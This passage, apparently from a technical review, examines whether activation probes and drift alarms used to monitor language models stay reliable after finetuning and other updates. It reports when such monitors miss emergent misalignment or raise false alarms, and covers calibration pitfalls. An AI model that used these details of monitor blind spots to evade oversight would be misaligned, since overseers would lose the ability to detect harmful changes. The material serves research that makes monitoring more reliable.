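Tsatsos's results agree fairly well with Duan's where their data overlap. Tsatsos's probes lost almost no AUC after much heavier training, which seems to contradict Duan, but they were trained on XSTest. Duan used the same dataset for refusal-compliance, the most stable concept in the benchmark. Differences in prompt format, choice of layer and other details could explain part of the remaining gap.

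### What predicted failure, and what repaired it

Duan also tried to predict each probe's loss from information available before the update. Predictions based on the type of update, the concept, the model and the layer had a rank correlation of 0.67 with the actual changes. Adding the old probe's performance and measures of the old activations, such as the distance between class means, raised the correlation only to 0.70.

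Predictions for a type of update absent from the training data had a correlation of 0.72, compared with 0.58 for the best lookup table of average losses. For an unseen model, the gain over the lookup table was only 0.03, and this test is weak because the study included two models. The predictor can help an auditor decide which probes to check first, but it can't show whether a low cosine predicts failure because it uses no measurement from the updated model.

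Most failures were repairable. In 42 cases, fresh probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC. Duan also fitted maps from the new activations to the old ones, using the same unlabelled prompts in both models. Applying the frozen probe to the mapped activations worked in all 111 cases that needed repair. For personal information, the repaired AUC was 0.853 to 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates. Random rotations and maps fitted on mismatched prompts failed, so the repair depended on matching each prompt's activations in the two models. These results support drift rather than concept loss for most of the tested probes, though a high median recovery doesn't rule out concept loss in individual cases.

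Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, describe each activation by its angles to the activations of 300 or 600 reference prompts and train the probe on those angles. Rotating the whole space doesn't change the angles, so the method doesn't require fitting a map. They report that these probes kept their performance better than ordinary ones after model updates.

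Their main tests moved probes between separately trained models. On average, the probes kept at least 85% of their AUC margin above chance, but some did much worse. When probes predicted the correct answers to two-choice questions from TruthfulQA, the AUC fell from 0.891 within a model to 0.725 between models, keeping only 58% of that margin. Each model's own probe could still recover the information, so a frozen probe can fail without any concept loss, even if rotation doesn't affect it.

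### An alarm based on displacement along fixed directions

A drift alarm can also measure how far activations have moved along a model's original concept directions. *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) used this measurement to detect emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions.

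They computed seven mean-difference directions in each original model: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility, sycophancy and confidence. At regular points in training, they averaged the activations for 115 neutral prompts and measured how far this average had moved along each direction. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, then estimated the rate of misaligned answers from the seven numbers and triggered an alarm if the estimate exceeded 6%. Because this method uses only average activations on neutral prompts, it measures translation, not the rotation of any concept.

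Nghiem and colleagues calibrated the alarm on four training datasets and tested it on three others, in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. It missed 4 of 217 dangerous checkpoints (1.8%) and flagged 5 of 251 safe ones (2.0%). All five false alarms came from runs that later became dangerous. But the alarm rarely gave advance warning. In 16 of the 24 dangerous runs, it first went off at the checkpoint where behaviour crossed the limit. It went off earlier in four runs and later in the other four.

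Replacing the seven traits with concepts such as formality and humour raised the share of missed dangerous checkpoints to 36.9%, and replacing them with random directions raised it to 43.9%. Measuring the total distance that the average activation had moved missed 24.0% of dangerous checkpoints.

The low error rates depend on the calibration data resembling the test data. All dangerous test runs used bad financial or professional advice, and the calibration data included bad medical advice. When Nghiem and colleagues left the medical data out of calibration and tested on it, the alarm missed 85% to 100% of dangerous checkpoints in three of the four models. Broader calibration data helped, and an alarm calibrated on data that included reckless sports but no harmful-advice datasets missed only 7.6% of the dangerous checkpoints.

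An alarm based only on displacement along the main axis of drift gave many false positives during long harmless training. Nghiem and colleagues trained the models for 626 steps on ordinary Alpaca instructions. The rate of misaligned answers stayed below 6%, but the alarm flagged about 69% of the checkpoints. They then added a long harmless run to the calibration data and the number of training steps as an input to the alarm. The new version flagged none of the Alpaca checkpoints in three models and 2.8% in Gemma. It also detected every dangerous checkpoint in a long run on financial advice.

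The improved alarm went off when the estimated probability of danger exceeded 0.5, and it worked only within a narrow range of thresholds. A threshold of 0.4 would have flagged 25% of the harmless checkpoints in Qwen, and one of 0.6 would have missed 26% of the dangerous ones in Llama.

Changing the kind of training also caused errors. The original alarm missed about 22% of dangerous checkpoints when all the weights were trained instead of a LoRA adapter, although it still ranked checkpoints well. When training started from an already misaligned model, the alarm missed every dangerous checkpoint, because displacement from the starting point doesn't measure how misaligned the model already was.

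### Alarms based on the shape of the whole space

*The Geometric Canary* tests three alarms that compare all the activations and use no concept labels. Procrustes distance measures the mismatch that remains after the best rotation. Shesha calculates the cosine distance between every pair of prompts in each model, then compares the two models' rankings of those distances. CKA (centered kernel alignment) also compares patterns of similarity between prompts.

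The 38.7% false-alarm rate mentioned earlier, for Procrustes distance on changes that barely affected task accuracy, comes from a figure caption, which gives 6.5% for Shesha. The main text gives 44% for Procrustes and 7.3% for both Shesha and CKA, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

Much of the gap seems to come from the thresholds. The paper applies a 5% threshold to all three measures in its noise experiments, and apparently does the same when it counts false alarms. But the measures have different scales. After a minimal change to the models, Procrustes distance was 1.50% and Shesha drift was 0.04%. With a separate threshold for each measure, set to give 5% false alarms, Procrustes detected 85.4% of the harmful changes and Shesha 90.2%. Their AUCs were almost equal, at 0.988 and 0.990, so Procrustes distance is nearly as informative as Shesha drift but needs a higher threshold.

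These tests used artificial changes to the weights, and accuracy on one task doesn't show whether a safety concept survived. The paper also states that Shesha can detect rotations. This is true of the version that compares different sets of coordinates within one model. But the version that measures drift between two models would miss a rotation that makes every frozen probe useless, because rotating the whole space leaves all pairwise cosine distances unchanged.

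### Setting a threshold from harmless updates

None of these alarms uses the cosine between old and new mean-difference directions, so their error rates don't apply to it. An auditor who wants a cosine alarm has to calibrate one, after first deciding what it should detect. An update is harmless to a monitor if the frozen probe still works at its old threshold, and harmless to the concept itself if a newly fitted probe still works.

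The auditor then collects updates that passed this test, calculates the cosine for each, and uses one of the low values as the threshold. If the next harmless update comes from the same distribution as m earlier ones, the probability that its cosine is lower than all of theirs is 1/(m + 1). Setting the threshold at the lowest of 19 values therefore gives an expected false-alarm rate of 5%, and a rate of 1% requires 99 updates. Repeated training runs on one dataset give a less reliable threshold than the same number of different updates, because the runs may all differ from the next update in the same way.

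Suppose the invented company has 19 earlier updates that left its frozen probe working, and the lowest cosine among them was 0.68. The new value of 0.53 would set off the alarm. The alarm would correctly warn of a problem with the monitor, but it would be a false alarm if read as a sign that the model had lost the concept.

The harmless comparisons must use the same statistic as the live check and, as with split-half agreement, the same sample size. Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026) demonstrated the effect of a mismatch in *Recursive Governance*, which simulated software agents and calculated vectors from the text of their reasoning. When they set the threshold by comparing two halves of the baseline data, the alarm flagged about 90% of unchanged agents in the highest-risk group. When they resampled the data to match the live comparison, it flagged none of the unchanged agents and all of those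 that had drifted.

The same error can occur with concept directions. If two independent estimates from 500 prompts per class agree at 0.98 in an unchanged model, estimates from 50 prompts per class should agree at only about 0.83. A threshold of 0.95 set using the larger samples would flag an unchanged model whenever the auditor used the smaller ones.

The auditor can estimate only the false-alarm rate from harmless updates. Estimating how many harmful updates the alarm misses requires examples of harmful updates, and the results of Nghiem and colleagues suggest that these should cover several kinds of harm. How often an alarm is right also depends on how common harmful updates are. If one update in 20 is harmful, an alarm that misses 2% of harmful updates and goes off for 2% of harmless ones is right about 72% of the times it goes off. With a false-alarm rate of 44%, it would be right only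 about 11% of the time, even if it never missed a harmful update.

No single cosine cut-off works for every probe, even without sampling error. Suppose a monitor needs an AUC of at least 0.90, which corresponds to a separation of 1.81 standard deviations. By the cos θ rule, a frozen probe whose classes are six standard deviations apart meets this requirement at a cosine as low as 0.30. With classes three standard deviations apart, the limit is 0.60, and with two it is 0.91. Unequal spread within the classes changes these limits, and a probe within its limit can still fail if the threshold shifts or the classes lose separation.
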